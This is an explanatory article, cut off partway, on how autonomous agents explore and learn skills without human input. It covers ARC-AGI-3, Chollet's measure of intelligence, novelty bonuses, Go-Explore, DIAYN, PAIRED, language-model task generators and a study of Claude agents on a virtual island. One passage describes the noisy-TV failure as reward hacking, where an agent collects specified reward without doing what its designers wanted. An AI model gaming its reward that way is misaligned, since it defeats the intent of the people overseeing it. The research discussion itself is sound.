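# How autonomous agents learn skills in unknown environments, and how far they can do it without human input

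## What it means to learn skills in an unknown environment without human input

An autonomous agent is a program or robot that observes an environment, chooses actions in it and has to deal with the results. Engineers have mostly built such agents for settings they could describe in advance. A chess program starts with the rules of chess, for example, and a welding robot repeats programmed movements. In an unknown environment, nobody has told the agent the rules, the dangers or the goal, or trained it on them, so it has to find out by acting. Research on this problem draws on robotics, reinforcement learning (the study of machines that improve by trial and error) and, more recently, large language models, which developers now run as agents with tools and memory. The research has practical uses in machines such as household robots and driverless cars, which will eventually meet something their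 makers did not plan for, perhaps with nobody there to help.

Companies and researchers often say agents can handle all this with little or no human input. How true that is depends a lot on which human input they mean.

### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI competitions, describes a small, simple example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. The player is not told what the keys do or which shapes matter. An AI model receives a prompt of a few sentences saying that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to work out for itself what counts as winning. The grid changes only after the player acts, so reaction speed does not matter.

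Here the model is the agent and the game is its environment. The picture on the grid is an *observation*, and each key press or click is an *action*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. A crude policy would be "press the left key until the block stops moving". A *reward* is a number that a learning agent receives, measuring how good a result was. The simplest reward for these games would be 1 for finishing a level and 0 for everything else, but the agent would rarely receive a 1. Random play wins the opening level of one game, ls20, once in 355 attempts, and the designers ran a random player for a million steps to check that it could not beat the later levels. An agent that learned only from this reward would have nothing to learn from for a long time.

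A *skill* is a reusable way of acting that reliably brings about a certain result in certain situations. For example, an agent has learned a skill if it can push a block around a corner in one level and do it again in the next, where the corner is somewhere else. Memorizing the key presses that solved the first level would not be enough, because they will fail when the layout changes.

The picture may also leave things out. When the designers map one of their games by computer, they identify each position by its picture together with a hidden state, which allows for identical pictures that lead to different results. Researchers call a problem of this shape a partially observed Markov decision process. At each step *t* the environment is in a state *s* that the agent cannot see in full. The agent gets an observation *o*, picks an action *a* and collects a reward *r*, and the environment moves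 on:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ, aₜ),  oₜ ~ O(sₜ),  rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ),  aₜ ~ π(o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

The sign ~ marks a draw from a probability distribution. T contains the rules by which the environment changes, O determines what the agent can observe of the state, R assigns rewards to results, and π is the policy. The policy takes in the whole history of observations and actions because the latest observation alone may not be enough to identify the environment's state. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The agent controls only π, and the usual aim is to find a π that collects as much reward as possible on average. In an unknown environment, the agent is not given T, O or R and has only its observations, sometimes the rewards, and whatever it can infer from them.

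### What can be unknown

An agent may not know what the keys do, which is part of T, or what counts as winning, which is part of R. Dangers are also part of T and R, but they are worth naming separately because agents usually learn by trying things, and trying something dangerous can cause harm, such as a fall down a staircase behind a door. The agent may also not know what kind of situation it is in: which patches of colour are objects, whether anything else in the scene has a goal of its own, or whether the task is to find a route or to sort things.

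These kinds of ignorance do not always go together. The player of an *ARC-AGI-3* game knows neither the rules nor the goal but is in little danger, since in games with an undo key it can reverse a bad move with one more key press. An agent that looks after a company's servers may know the goal and most of the rules, but a single command could still delete something it cannot restore.

A new instance of a familiar task is much easier to handle than an unknown environment. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. A program that has learned from many labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs meets known unknowns, because each photograph is new to it only in ways the programmers prepared for. Chollet calls the ability to handle these local generalization, or robustness. Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability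 to handle a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the makers could not have foreseen. One of his examples is a robot that enters a kitchen it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met before.

By this standard, some tests on "unseen" material are weaker than they look. CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, two games for testing reinforcement learning, present levels that the agent has never played. But the developers have the program that generates those levels and can use it to make as many practice levels as they like, so the agent is tested on new levels from a generator it has already trained on.

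A situation can be new to an agent but not to its developers. For example, a chess program may respond correctly to an opening it has never encountered because its programmer wrote the reply into the code. Chollet therefore separates system-centric generalization, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalization, where it is new to both the system and its developers. Only developer-aware generalization shows that the agent handled the situation by itself.

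### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's definition of intelligence also considers where an ability came from. He defines intelligence as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Judging that efficiency requires accounting for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differed from what it had practised. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent by this definition.

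In his formal definition, Chollet separates the system from its skills. During training, the system writes a "skill program", which responds to a situation. The task returns a score and some feedback, and the system updates itself and writes a new skill program. During evaluation, the last skill program runs alone on new situations. For example, a neural network that has finished training on one game is a skill program, and the procedure that trained it is the system whose intelligence is being measured. Chollet says he separates the two phases for the purpose of measurement. In real use the whole system keeps adapting, which he treats as more training with the feedback left blank.

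A score on a practised task measures only the skill program, and Chollet points out that developers can raise it by building in knowledge of the task or adding practice. An extreme example is a lookup table that stores a suitable action for a dense sample of the situations in a video game and, in any other situation, copies the action for the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data, it would play that game well but gain nothing useful for any other. OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, is a real example. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found strategies that beat it reliably. It had also only played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

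Chollet presents this definition as one of several useful ones, and accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do a specified task. Someone buying a chess program, for example, need not care how it learned to play well. When the makers can't specify the task beforehand, as in much of robotics, how the agent acquired a skill matters more, because skill that comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data gives little reason to expect that the agent will manage the next task. The 2019 paper's judgment that deep-learning systems achieved only local generalization is now dated, since *ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet co-designed, credits the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 with some ability to adapt to tasks further from their training.

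### The claim and its wording

Building machines that can handle unfamiliar tasks is an old ambition. Chollet cites a paraphrase of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, in which the goal of the field is to have machines do "tasks they have never seen". The current version of this idea is the claim that autonomous agents can learn skills in unknown environments without significant human input.

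American law uses similar words. Section 238(g) of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2019, which Congress wrote to organise the Defense Department's work on AI, lists five alternatives under "artificial intelligence" (Justia, *2020 US Code*, 2020). The first covers a system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", or one that "can learn from experience and improve performance when exposed to data sets". The other four cover systems that solve tasks requiring human-like abilities such as perception or planning, systems meant to think or act like a human, techniques for approximating a cognitive task, and systems meant to act rationally, including software agents and robots that pursue goals.

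The "or" matters. A system that works unsupervised in unpredictable conditions and never learns anything qualifies, and so does one that learns under constant supervision. Congress did not require any system to do both. "Oversight" is also narrower than "input": a robot that learns from a hundred demonstrations and then works alone has had no oversight on the job and a great deal of input before it. Mark Dalton, in *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, a commentary for Aspen Digital's 2026 collection of AI definitions, objects that the text sets no threshold for "significant". The White House budget office, OMB, has since adopted the definition in its rules for federal agencies' use of AI, and tells agencies to read it as including systems that are "fully autonomous, partially autonomous, and not autonomous". On that reading autonomy is not even a condition. (OMB does exclude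 systems that learn solely by repeating an observed practice exactly.)

The European Union's AI Act makes autonomy a condition for being an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Recital 12 describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system meets this condition even if a person must supply its input, as long as it then produces an output by itself. Adaptiveness, meaning that the system's behaviour changes through self-learning while in use, is optional because of the word "may".

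Lawmakers wrote both definitions to settle which systems a law covers. They are no evidence that any system can learn an unfamiliar task alone.

Companies use looser language. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoid robots, speaks of "self-evolving robots", according to TechRadar's *Unitree says its 'self-evolving robots' are the next big leap for humanoids*. The phrase could describe a robot that improves with nobody involved or one whose engineers retrain it on the data it collects. Reimagine Robotics, which announced its plans in August 2026, advertises robots that learn on the job. According to Evertiq's *Reimagine Robotics goes public with robots that ‘learn on the job’* (2026), a worker shows the robot what to do, watches it attempt the task and corrects it immediately. The selling point is that a factory doesn't need a specialist programmer each time a task changes. That may well be a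 saving, but the worker does a lot of the teaching.

### Three kinds of human input

Human input can be divided by when people provide it. *Human input during the task* is what they contribute while the agent is working, such as approvals, corrections, answers to its questions or taking over the controls. *Human input for the task* is what they prepare beforehand for a particular task or environment, such as demonstrations, a reward, a goal, instructions or special tools. *Human input to the system* is the general training data, design and engineering that exist before anyone has a particular task in mind. Someone who says that an agent learns without human input may mean any of these three kinds. The Reimagine worker, who demonstrates first and corrects afterwards, provides input both for the task and during it.

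An agent can work without human input during a task and still depend entirely on what people gave it beforehand. The ARC Prize Foundation has released a harness (the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act) that scores 100% on all 25 public *ARC-AGI-3* games by replaying moves that human players made earlier. Nobody intervenes during play, so someone who saw only the screen would take it for a flawless autonomous player. But people designed and wrote the software and supplied the whole solution to each game. The harness has learned no skill and is useless in any game for which it has no recording.

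The Foundation published the replay harness to make a point about scores on public games, and anyone who inspects it can see that it doesn't learn. Subtler human help is harder to discount. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built for that family of games. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The model chose its own moves, but it used strategies and tools that people had provided.

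Every agent needs human input to the system. As Chollet points out, learning from data requires assumptions about the data, and a machine gets these from the people who designed it or from the material they trained it on. Humans start with assumptions too. On the psychological theory that Chollet adopts, they start life expecting objects to persist and to move as wholes, and expecting some of them to act for a purpose. The *ARC-AGI-3* designers tried to make games that need only this kind of knowledge, so a person who solves one has had no preparation for that specific task, though in a sense a few hundred million years of evolution have provided general preparation.

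That leaves a version of the claim worth testing, in which people may prepare the system in general but may not prepare it for the task or help it during the task. The Foundation expects future general AI to meet this standard, writing that it "will not need task-specific external handholding to approach new tasks". The line between general and task-specific preparation can still be unclear, because general training data may happen to contain the task. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier series of its puzzles, the model's written reasoning matched colours to the number codes used in those puzzles, although the prompt had not mentioned the codes. The Foundation concluded that its puzzles were well represented in what the model had learned. Whether such material counts as general or task-specific preparation depends on how closely it resembles the test, and nobody can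 tell that by watching the agent work.

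## How an agent explores and chooses what to practise

When success is as rare as it is in the *ARC-AGI-3* games, the reward for finishing a task gives an agent too little to learn from. Researchers therefore often add a second reward, which the agent computes for itself. They call it an intrinsic reward, and the reward that comes with the task an extrinsic one. At each step the agent learns from a weighted sum of the two:

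r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The constant β sets how much the agent's intrinsic reward counts. If nobody has set a task, the extrinsic reward is zero and the agent learns from the intrinsic reward alone. People still write the formula for the intrinsic reward, but they can do so without knowing which environment the agent will enter, so it is part of the system's general preparation.

### Rewarding what is new

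The simplest intrinsic reward is based on counting visits. Each visit to a state gives the agent a bonus of b/√N, where N is the number of times it has visited that state, including the current visit, and b is a constant. With b = 1, the first visit to a room is worth 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so an agent that maximises its reward will tend to head for the rooms it has visited least. The formula uses a square root because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the bonus roughly tracks how much the agent still has to learn about a place. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) credits the formula to Strehl and Littman (2008) and also describes a bonus that gives 1 for the first visit and nothing afterwards. Both bonuses shrink as the agent revisits states, which makes learning harder because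 the reward keeps changing.

Counting also requires the agent to recognise a state it has been in before. A robot's camera hardly ever produces exactly the same image twice, so almost every N would be 1 and almost every bonus would be the same. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) uses "pseudo-counts" instead. A model estimates how probable each image is, given the images so far, and the agent converts changes in that estimate into a count. An image the agent has never seen can therefore have a count above zero if it resembles earlier ones.

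Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, did without counts. Their method uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same x. The predictor network learns, from the observations the agent collects, to produce the same numbers. Its squared error is the bonus:

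bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the bonus is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on unseen images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples rose.

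The main test was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Agents that received only the bonus, not the game's score, consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. When agents also received the score, the best one often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. This was the first method to beat the average human at the game without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Most runs used 1.97 billion frames, about a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

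The agents explored more when Burda and colleagues let them count bonuses they might earn after a "game over". If the count stops when the character dies, the agent has little reason to risk a jump towards a secret room. If it continues, the agent loses only the time it takes to play back to the same point. The bonus also often spiked when the character lost a life. This is harmless in a game that restarts, but the same indifference to dying would be dangerous in a machine that can break.

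### The noisy television

Another way to reward novelty is to have the agent predict what it will observe next and use its prediction error as the reward. This fails when part of the environment is random. Suppose a lamp is on (1) or off (0) with equal probability, and a door always opens when the agent pushes it. The best prediction for the lamp is 0.5, so the squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error for the door falls to zero after a few pushes. An agent that maximises its prediction error will therefore leave the door and keep watching the lamp, where it has nothing to learn. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment with a television that shows static.

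In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), the experimenters put a television in a virtual maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents consistently reached the maze's reward after long training. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes the problem as reward hacking, in which an agent collects the reward people specified without doing what they wanted.

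Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because its predictor has to match a fixed function of the current image, not predict the next one. A television that flips between a few pictures soon stops producing reward. One that keeps showing new pictures is harder to deal with, because each new picture produces reward again.

The older answer is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in prediction error. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. The lamp's error is 0.25 both before and after training, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. The door gives a reward only while the agent is learning how it works. Burda and colleagues knew of this approach in 2018 but thought it took too much computation to use on a large scale.

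Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found a cheaper way to do it, which they call Learning Progress Monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation, and the agent retrains it at intervals. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before the latest retraining. The reward is the difference:

r_intrinsic = (expected log error before retraining) − (log error now)

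Because of the logarithm, halving the error always earns the agent a reward of ln 2, or about 0.69, whether the error fell from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. The agent could instead save the old network and compare it directly with the new one, but Hou and colleagues prove that a comparison with a single earlier version can be negative even when the model has learned something. Averaging over earlier errors avoids this problem, at least under the simple noise model their proofs assume.

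They tested how well several bonuses work when there is noise, using a simulated car that has to explore a valley. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and returns random numbers in place of the real observation. The table gives the share of 100 regions that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM (learning progress) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
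| Ensemble (disagreement among several prediction models) | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| IDF (prediction error, limited to what the agent can affect) | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

LPM lost the least, but without noise it covered less ground than several other methods. Its lead over the ensemble in the noisy version is also smaller than the variation between its runs. IDF ignores random events that the agent cannot influence, which doesn't help here because the agent sets off the noise itself.

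The results in a 3D maze with 2,176 positions were similar. LPM visited the most positions when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states visited the most (1,276). On Space Invaders, the method with the best score in the normal game scored nothing once noise was added, while LPM's score fell by 3.9%. Rewarding progress therefore defends well against noise, but a pattern too hard for the agent's present model also produces no progress, so the agent may abandon something it could have learned later.

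### Going back before going on

When exploration bonuses fade, an agent can fail to reach areas it has not yet explored. Suppose a long corridor leads to a large unexplored hall. After a few trips, the agent has used up the bonuses along the corridor. If its policy then shifts towards something else, there are no bonuses to lead it back, and random moves are unlikely to take it down the whole corridor again.

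The remedy in *Go-Explore* (2019) is to remember promising places and return to them before trying anything new. The algorithm keeps an archive of "cells", which are interestingly different states of the game, together with the sequence of actions that led to each. At first the archive holds only the starting state. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive.
2. Return to it without any random moves.
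3. Explore from there with random moves.
4. Add any new cells, and the routes to them, to the archive.

The algorithm chooses a cell based on how often it has seen and chosen that cell, how often it has chosen it since last finding something new, and whether the neighbouring cells are already in the archive. A second phase turns the best routes into a policy that still works when conditions vary a little.

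Returning is easy in a simulator, which can restore a saved state, or replay the recorded actions if the game always responds in the same way. *TopoExplore* (2026), which adds a measure of the explored region's shape to the criteria for choosing cells, also calculates how much replaying limits exploration. If the environment resets every T steps and the way back takes ℓ steps, only T − ℓ steps remain for exploring. On a flat grid with T = 100, the agent has 10 steps left when it reaches a cell 90 steps away, and it can never reach more than 2T² + 2T + 1 = 20,201 cells. Restoring a saved state avoids this limit, but a physical robot can't do that. It would need a reliable skill for getting back, which may be part of what it is trying to learn.

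Researchers have since applied the idea to reasoning in language models. In *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025), the model writes out a solution, and the method then starts new attempts from the points where the model's predictions of what comes next were least certain. Returning to these points is easy because a language model can resume from any point in a text.

### Learning skills before there is a task

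Exploration tells an agent what is out there, but it doesn't necessarily give the agent skills it can call on. DIAYN, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, produces skills without a task by means of a guessing game. (The letters stand for "Diversity Is All You Need".) At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random, say from 1 to 4. The policy receives z along with the state s and acts on both. Another network, the discriminator, sees only the state and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z is in use. The reward is

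r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in the first place.

The formula follows from the aim that the states an agent visits should reveal which skill it is using. The standard measure of this is the mutual information between states S and skills Z:

I(S; Z) = E[log p(z|s) − log p(z)]

Here E stands for the average over skills and the states they lead to. The first term measures how confidently a perfect observer could name the skill after seeing the state, and the second how confidently the observer could name it beforehand. Nobody knows the true p(z|s), so DIAYN puts the discriminator's estimate q(z|s) in its place. This cannot overstate the average, because the average of log p(z|s) − log q(z|s) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Therefore

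I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z|s) − log p(z)]

and the agent's average reward is a lower bound on the quantity it is meant to increase. The discriminator learns to guess better, while the policy learns to reach states that make guessing easier. DIAYN also adds a bonus for varied actions, so that each skill covers as much ground as it can while remaining recognisable.

With four equally likely skills, p(z) = 1/4. If all four lead to the same states, the discriminator can do no better than q = 1/4, and the reward is ln(1/4) − ln(1/4) = 0. If every state reveals which skill is being used, q = 1 and the reward is ln 1 − ln(1/4) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability of 50%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. At 10%, the reward is about −0.92.

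Simulated robots trained in this way learned to walk and jump with no reward for doing either. But the formula doesn't measure usefulness. A household robot whose four skills were lying down in four different corners of a room would earn the full 1.39 at every step, and no set of four skills could earn more, even if it included useful ones such as opening a door or carrying a cup. Skills can also differ in a huge number of ways, most of which don't matter to anyone. Designers can narrow the choice by giving the discriminator only certain quantities, such as the robot's position, but then a person is deciding which differences count.

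### Finding tasks of the right difficulty

An agent also needs practice tasks it can learn from. It gains little from a task it always completes, and little from one it cannot complete at all. PAIRED, a method that Michael Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, trains a program to generate environments between these extremes. It relies on *regret*, the difference between the best score anyone could get in an environment and the score the agent actually gets. Since the best possible score is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its score instead:

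regret ≈ (antagonist's score) − (learner's score)

The generator's reward increases with the regret. In a maze where reaching the goal scores 1, the generator could wall off the goal, but then the learner and the antagonist would both score 0 and the regret would be 0. In an empty room both score 1, and the regret is again 0. The generator is rewarded only for a maze that the antagonist solves and the learner does not, and the antagonist's success proves that the maze can be solved. A generator rewarded simply for the learner's failures would wall off the goal every time. As the learner improves, it solves the old mazes, which then produce no regret, so the generator has to find harder ones.

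Agents trained with PAIRED generally did better in unfamiliar mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes built only to defeat them. However, the antagonist is an imperfect substitute for the best possible player, so a solvable maze that defeats both agents looks the same as an impossible one. The generator is also limited to the parts people gave it. If it can place only walls, a starting point and a goal, it can produce many mazes but no other kind of task.

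### Language models that propose tasks

A language model can describe kinds of task that nobody listed for it, and its training data includes a good deal of human writing about what is worth doing. In OMNI (2023), a model is given the tasks an agent can and cannot yet do and is prompted to suggest new ones that are both learnable and interesting. In its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), the model also writes the code for a new environment, including the test for success. Another model helps filter the results by judging which are interesting.

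*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses this cycle of proposing, implementing and judging to build an archive of skills. A language model reads a game's source code and writes each proposed skill as a short Python program. The program defines success and the conditions the agent must meet first, and links each condition to a skill already in the archive. To craft a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent needs wood, stone and a crafting table nearby. If it has no stone, the program directs it to the skill for mining stone, which may in turn lead to the skill for making a wooden pickaxe, until the agent reaches a skill it can attempt now. The agent earns a reward for each step, so to learn a new skill it has to learn only the last piece of behaviour.

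A second call to the language model checks each proposal for correctness, feasibility and novelty. The system then trains a copy of the agent on the proposed skill and keeps the skill only if the success rate rises by at least five percentage points. This test again measures learning progress, now for whole skills. Harder skills give a larger reward, roughly one divided by the success rate, up to a maximum of 10, so a skill that succeeds half the time gives a reward of about 2. The language model also rewrites skills that often fail. It takes no part in play, where a separate neural network learns every movement from scratch by reinforcement learning.

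Bornemann and colleagues first tested CODE-SHARP on Craftax-Classic, a 2D survival game with 22 achievements defined by people. They removed all mention of the achievements from what the model could read. The trained agent's median success rate across the achievements was 94.8%, compared with 15.8% for OMNI and 8.1% for ELLM, a system that asks a language model for goals during play. The mean rates are closer, at 67.2%, 39.2% and 39.8% respectively, because all three agents managed the easy achievements and the median falls among the harder ones. The CODE-SHARP agent made iron tools in more than 94% of episodes and mined diamonds in 16%. When the researchers replaced the linked skills with fixed lists of steps, the median fell to 38.9%.

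In a longer run of about three days on an extended version of the game, the system found an average of 90 skills. One was to walk to the edge of the lit area in a dark mine and place a torch there. An agent that keeps repeating this skill ends up exploring the mine. A language model then combined the skills into plans for four difficult tasks. The agent scored 50.5 on these tasks without training on them, about the same as an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task (47.9). In this run, the researchers kept the character's health above a minimum so that episodes would not end early.

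These are strong results for an agent given no task, but the environment was hardly unknown, since the language model was given the game's complete rules. A test in a simulated kitchen is more informative, because the model received only a description of the starting state. The agent's median success rate over 98 kitchen tasks was 66.7%, compared with 0% for both rivals. It scored 34.2% on tasks that need three sub-tasks and 6.9% on those that need four or more. However, a language model has already learned a lot about kitchens from its general training, and Bornemann and colleagues report that performance depends heavily on such prior learning when access to the environment is limited.

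Other agents choose what to practise from a record of what they can already do. Voyager, for instance, asks a language model for its next goal in Minecraft. GenericAgent, a 2026 system that automates work on a person's computer, uses a numerical score. It keeps a list of its skills by category, with a count of how often it has used each one. When it is idle, it scores candidate tasks from 1 to 10 for breadth (B), depth (D), utility (U) and innovation (I), and combines the four:

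S = 0.3B + 0.2D + 0.3U + 0.2I

Breadth favours categories that contain few skills, and depth favours skills the agent uses often:

B = 10 · max(0, 1 − n/(n̄ + 1)),  D = 10 · u/(u_max + 1)

Here n is the number of skills in the category, n̄ is the average number per category, u is the number of times the agent has used the skill, and u_max is the number of times it has used its most-used skill. Suppose a category holds one skill, the average is four, and the agent has used that skill 9 times against a maximum of 19. Then B = 8 and D = 4.5. A language model estimates utility and innovation. If it gives 7 for utility and 5 for innovation, S = 2.4 + 0.9 + 2.1 + 1.0 = 6.4.

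The system also adjusts the weights based on how often the agent uses each skill. If a task scored above 8 but the agent used the resulting skill fewer than three times in 30 days, the weight of the dimension that contributed most to the score falls by 10%. It rises by 10% if a task scored below 5 but the agent used the skill more than five times. Nobody assigns the practice tasks, but the person's everyday requests largely determine which skills the agent uses, and so affect what it practises next. The developers call this adjustment preliminary and don't yet have enough long-term data to show that it works.

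### Thirty hours on an island

All these methods use a formula or a fixed procedure to decide what is worth trying. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) examines what a capable language-model agent does without either. In October 2026, news outlets described the study as 13 AI agents exploring a virtual island for 30 hours. Each agent had its own copy of the island, so they never met.

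Each agent was the model Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. It received its observations as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things. The island had hills and raised platforms, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each session began with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue. Every hour, the software reset the island to its original state and cleared the agent's working text. The model's weights never changed, so the agent kept only the files it had written, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques.

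The agents built towers, climbed, laid out patterns of cubes and ran experiments. One agent set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled a rock at them. After accidentally throwing a ring into the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. In 13 runs from the same starting point, the agents developed quite different habits. One drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

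Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 agents four tasks it had not been told about, with an hour per task, and compared these agents with 13 others that were identical except for their empty memory files.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; most built by one agent: 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; most built by one agent: 6 |
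| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The tower task shows where the advantage came from. Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers, but throwing the rock hard produces more cubes, and nearly all the experienced agents had discovered this. One agent had learned this skill and stored it in its notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from its files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change.

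The designers had hidden the rock trick for the agents to find, but six agents also discovered a trick the designers had not known about. A block thrown in mid-jump also picks up the speed of the jump and flies much higher. Deleting this discovery from one agent's notes raised the time that agent needed to land a block on the Spire from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

It is less clear that the benefit came from play itself. The newcomers had no experience of the island, so the comparison shows only that 30 hours there help. No group spent those hours practising assigned tasks, so we don't know whether free exploration is a better use of them. The later tasks also took place on the same island, so the study did not test whether what the agents learned would help them in a different world.

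The agents also had some encouragement to explore. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies que leurs créateurs n’avaient pas* (2026) pointed out that a file described each of them as "naturally curious" and easily bored. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without that file and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, though they did not report how those agents would have done on the later tasks. The choice of model mattered more. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the same file but did far fewer kinds of things. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at UC Berkeley, told reporters the behaviour was impressive but evidence about the cognition behind it was still lacking.

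Thirty hours of experience also left some agents worse off. Two built towers only four blocks high in the tallest-tower task, lower than any newcomer's. One agent had noted that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them into position instead. The note was false, and the agent's towers grew significantly taller once the researchers deleted it. Another agent had tried jumping early, measured a rise of about two centimetres, and recorded the conclusion that jumping was useless for climbing as "verified". It also told itself not to waste time on the platforms, and it never set foot on one in 30 hours, although the other twelve agents learned to jump onto them.

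## How an agent works out the rules of an unfamiliar environment

An agent has to turn the observations it gathers while exploring into a correct account of what its actions do. One of the agents on the virtual island spent 30 hours acting on the false rule that jumping doesn't help with climbing. In an unfamiliar environment, an agent also has to work out the rules quickly. The agents that learned Montezuma's Revenge typically needed nearly two billion frames, but a household robot that needed even a thousand attempts to work out an unfamiliar tap would be of little use.

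Researchers have taken two main routes to faster adaptation. One is to train an agent beforehand on so many different tasks that it becomes good at working out new ones. The other is to have a general-purpose model build a description of the environment while it acts and check that description against what happens.

### Training an agent to learn

Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for one task. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, the training program keeps drawing new tasks and gives the agent several attempts, or trials, at each. The environment resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over all the trials together, averaged over tasks:

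maximise E[ Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ ]

Here k numbers the trials, t numbers the steps within a trial, and E is the average over tasks.

Suppose each task is a box with four buttons, only one of which opens it, and the agent gets eight trials of one press each. The right button differs from box to box. A policy without memory opens the box in two of the eight trials on average. A policy with memory can try a new button each time until the box opens and then keep pressing the same one. It presses 0, 1, 2 or 3 wrong buttons first, 1.5 on average, so it opens the box in an average of 6.5 trials. The agent learns to explore first and then use what it found because that earns the most reward, even without a bonus for exploring.

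After training, the weights stay fixed and the agent learns about each new box only through its memory. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Google DeepMind did this on a large scale in 2023 with its Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The agent trained in a simulated 3D world where the layout, the goal and the rules for what happens when objects touch changed from task to task. For example, two objects might vanish on contact and leave a third in their place. The designers gave the agent its goal but often hid some of the rules. A curriculum picked tasks at the edge of what the agent could do, much as PAIRED does with mazes. On tasks it had not trained on, AdA improved over a few trials about as fast as human players did. It tried combinations of objects, remembered the results and used the ones that worked.

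AdA's test tasks were new, but they took place in the same simulated world as its training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and rules. An agent trained this way becomes good at handling new situations that can arise in the world its designers built. Much of the novelty was in what Chollet calls known unknowns. Large language models also adapt in context, and their training covers far more varied material, so developers have increasingly used them for the second route.

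### Building a world model during the task

A *world model* is an agent's internal account of how the environment responds to its actions. The simplest kind is a map of what the agent has already seen. Blind Squirrel, an entry in a summer 2025 preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, recorded each screen as a point and each action as an arrow to the next screen. It came second with a score of 6.71%. StochasticGoose, by the company Tufa Labs, trained a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and won with 12.58%. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as informed search, because they tried as many actions as they could to find a winning combination.

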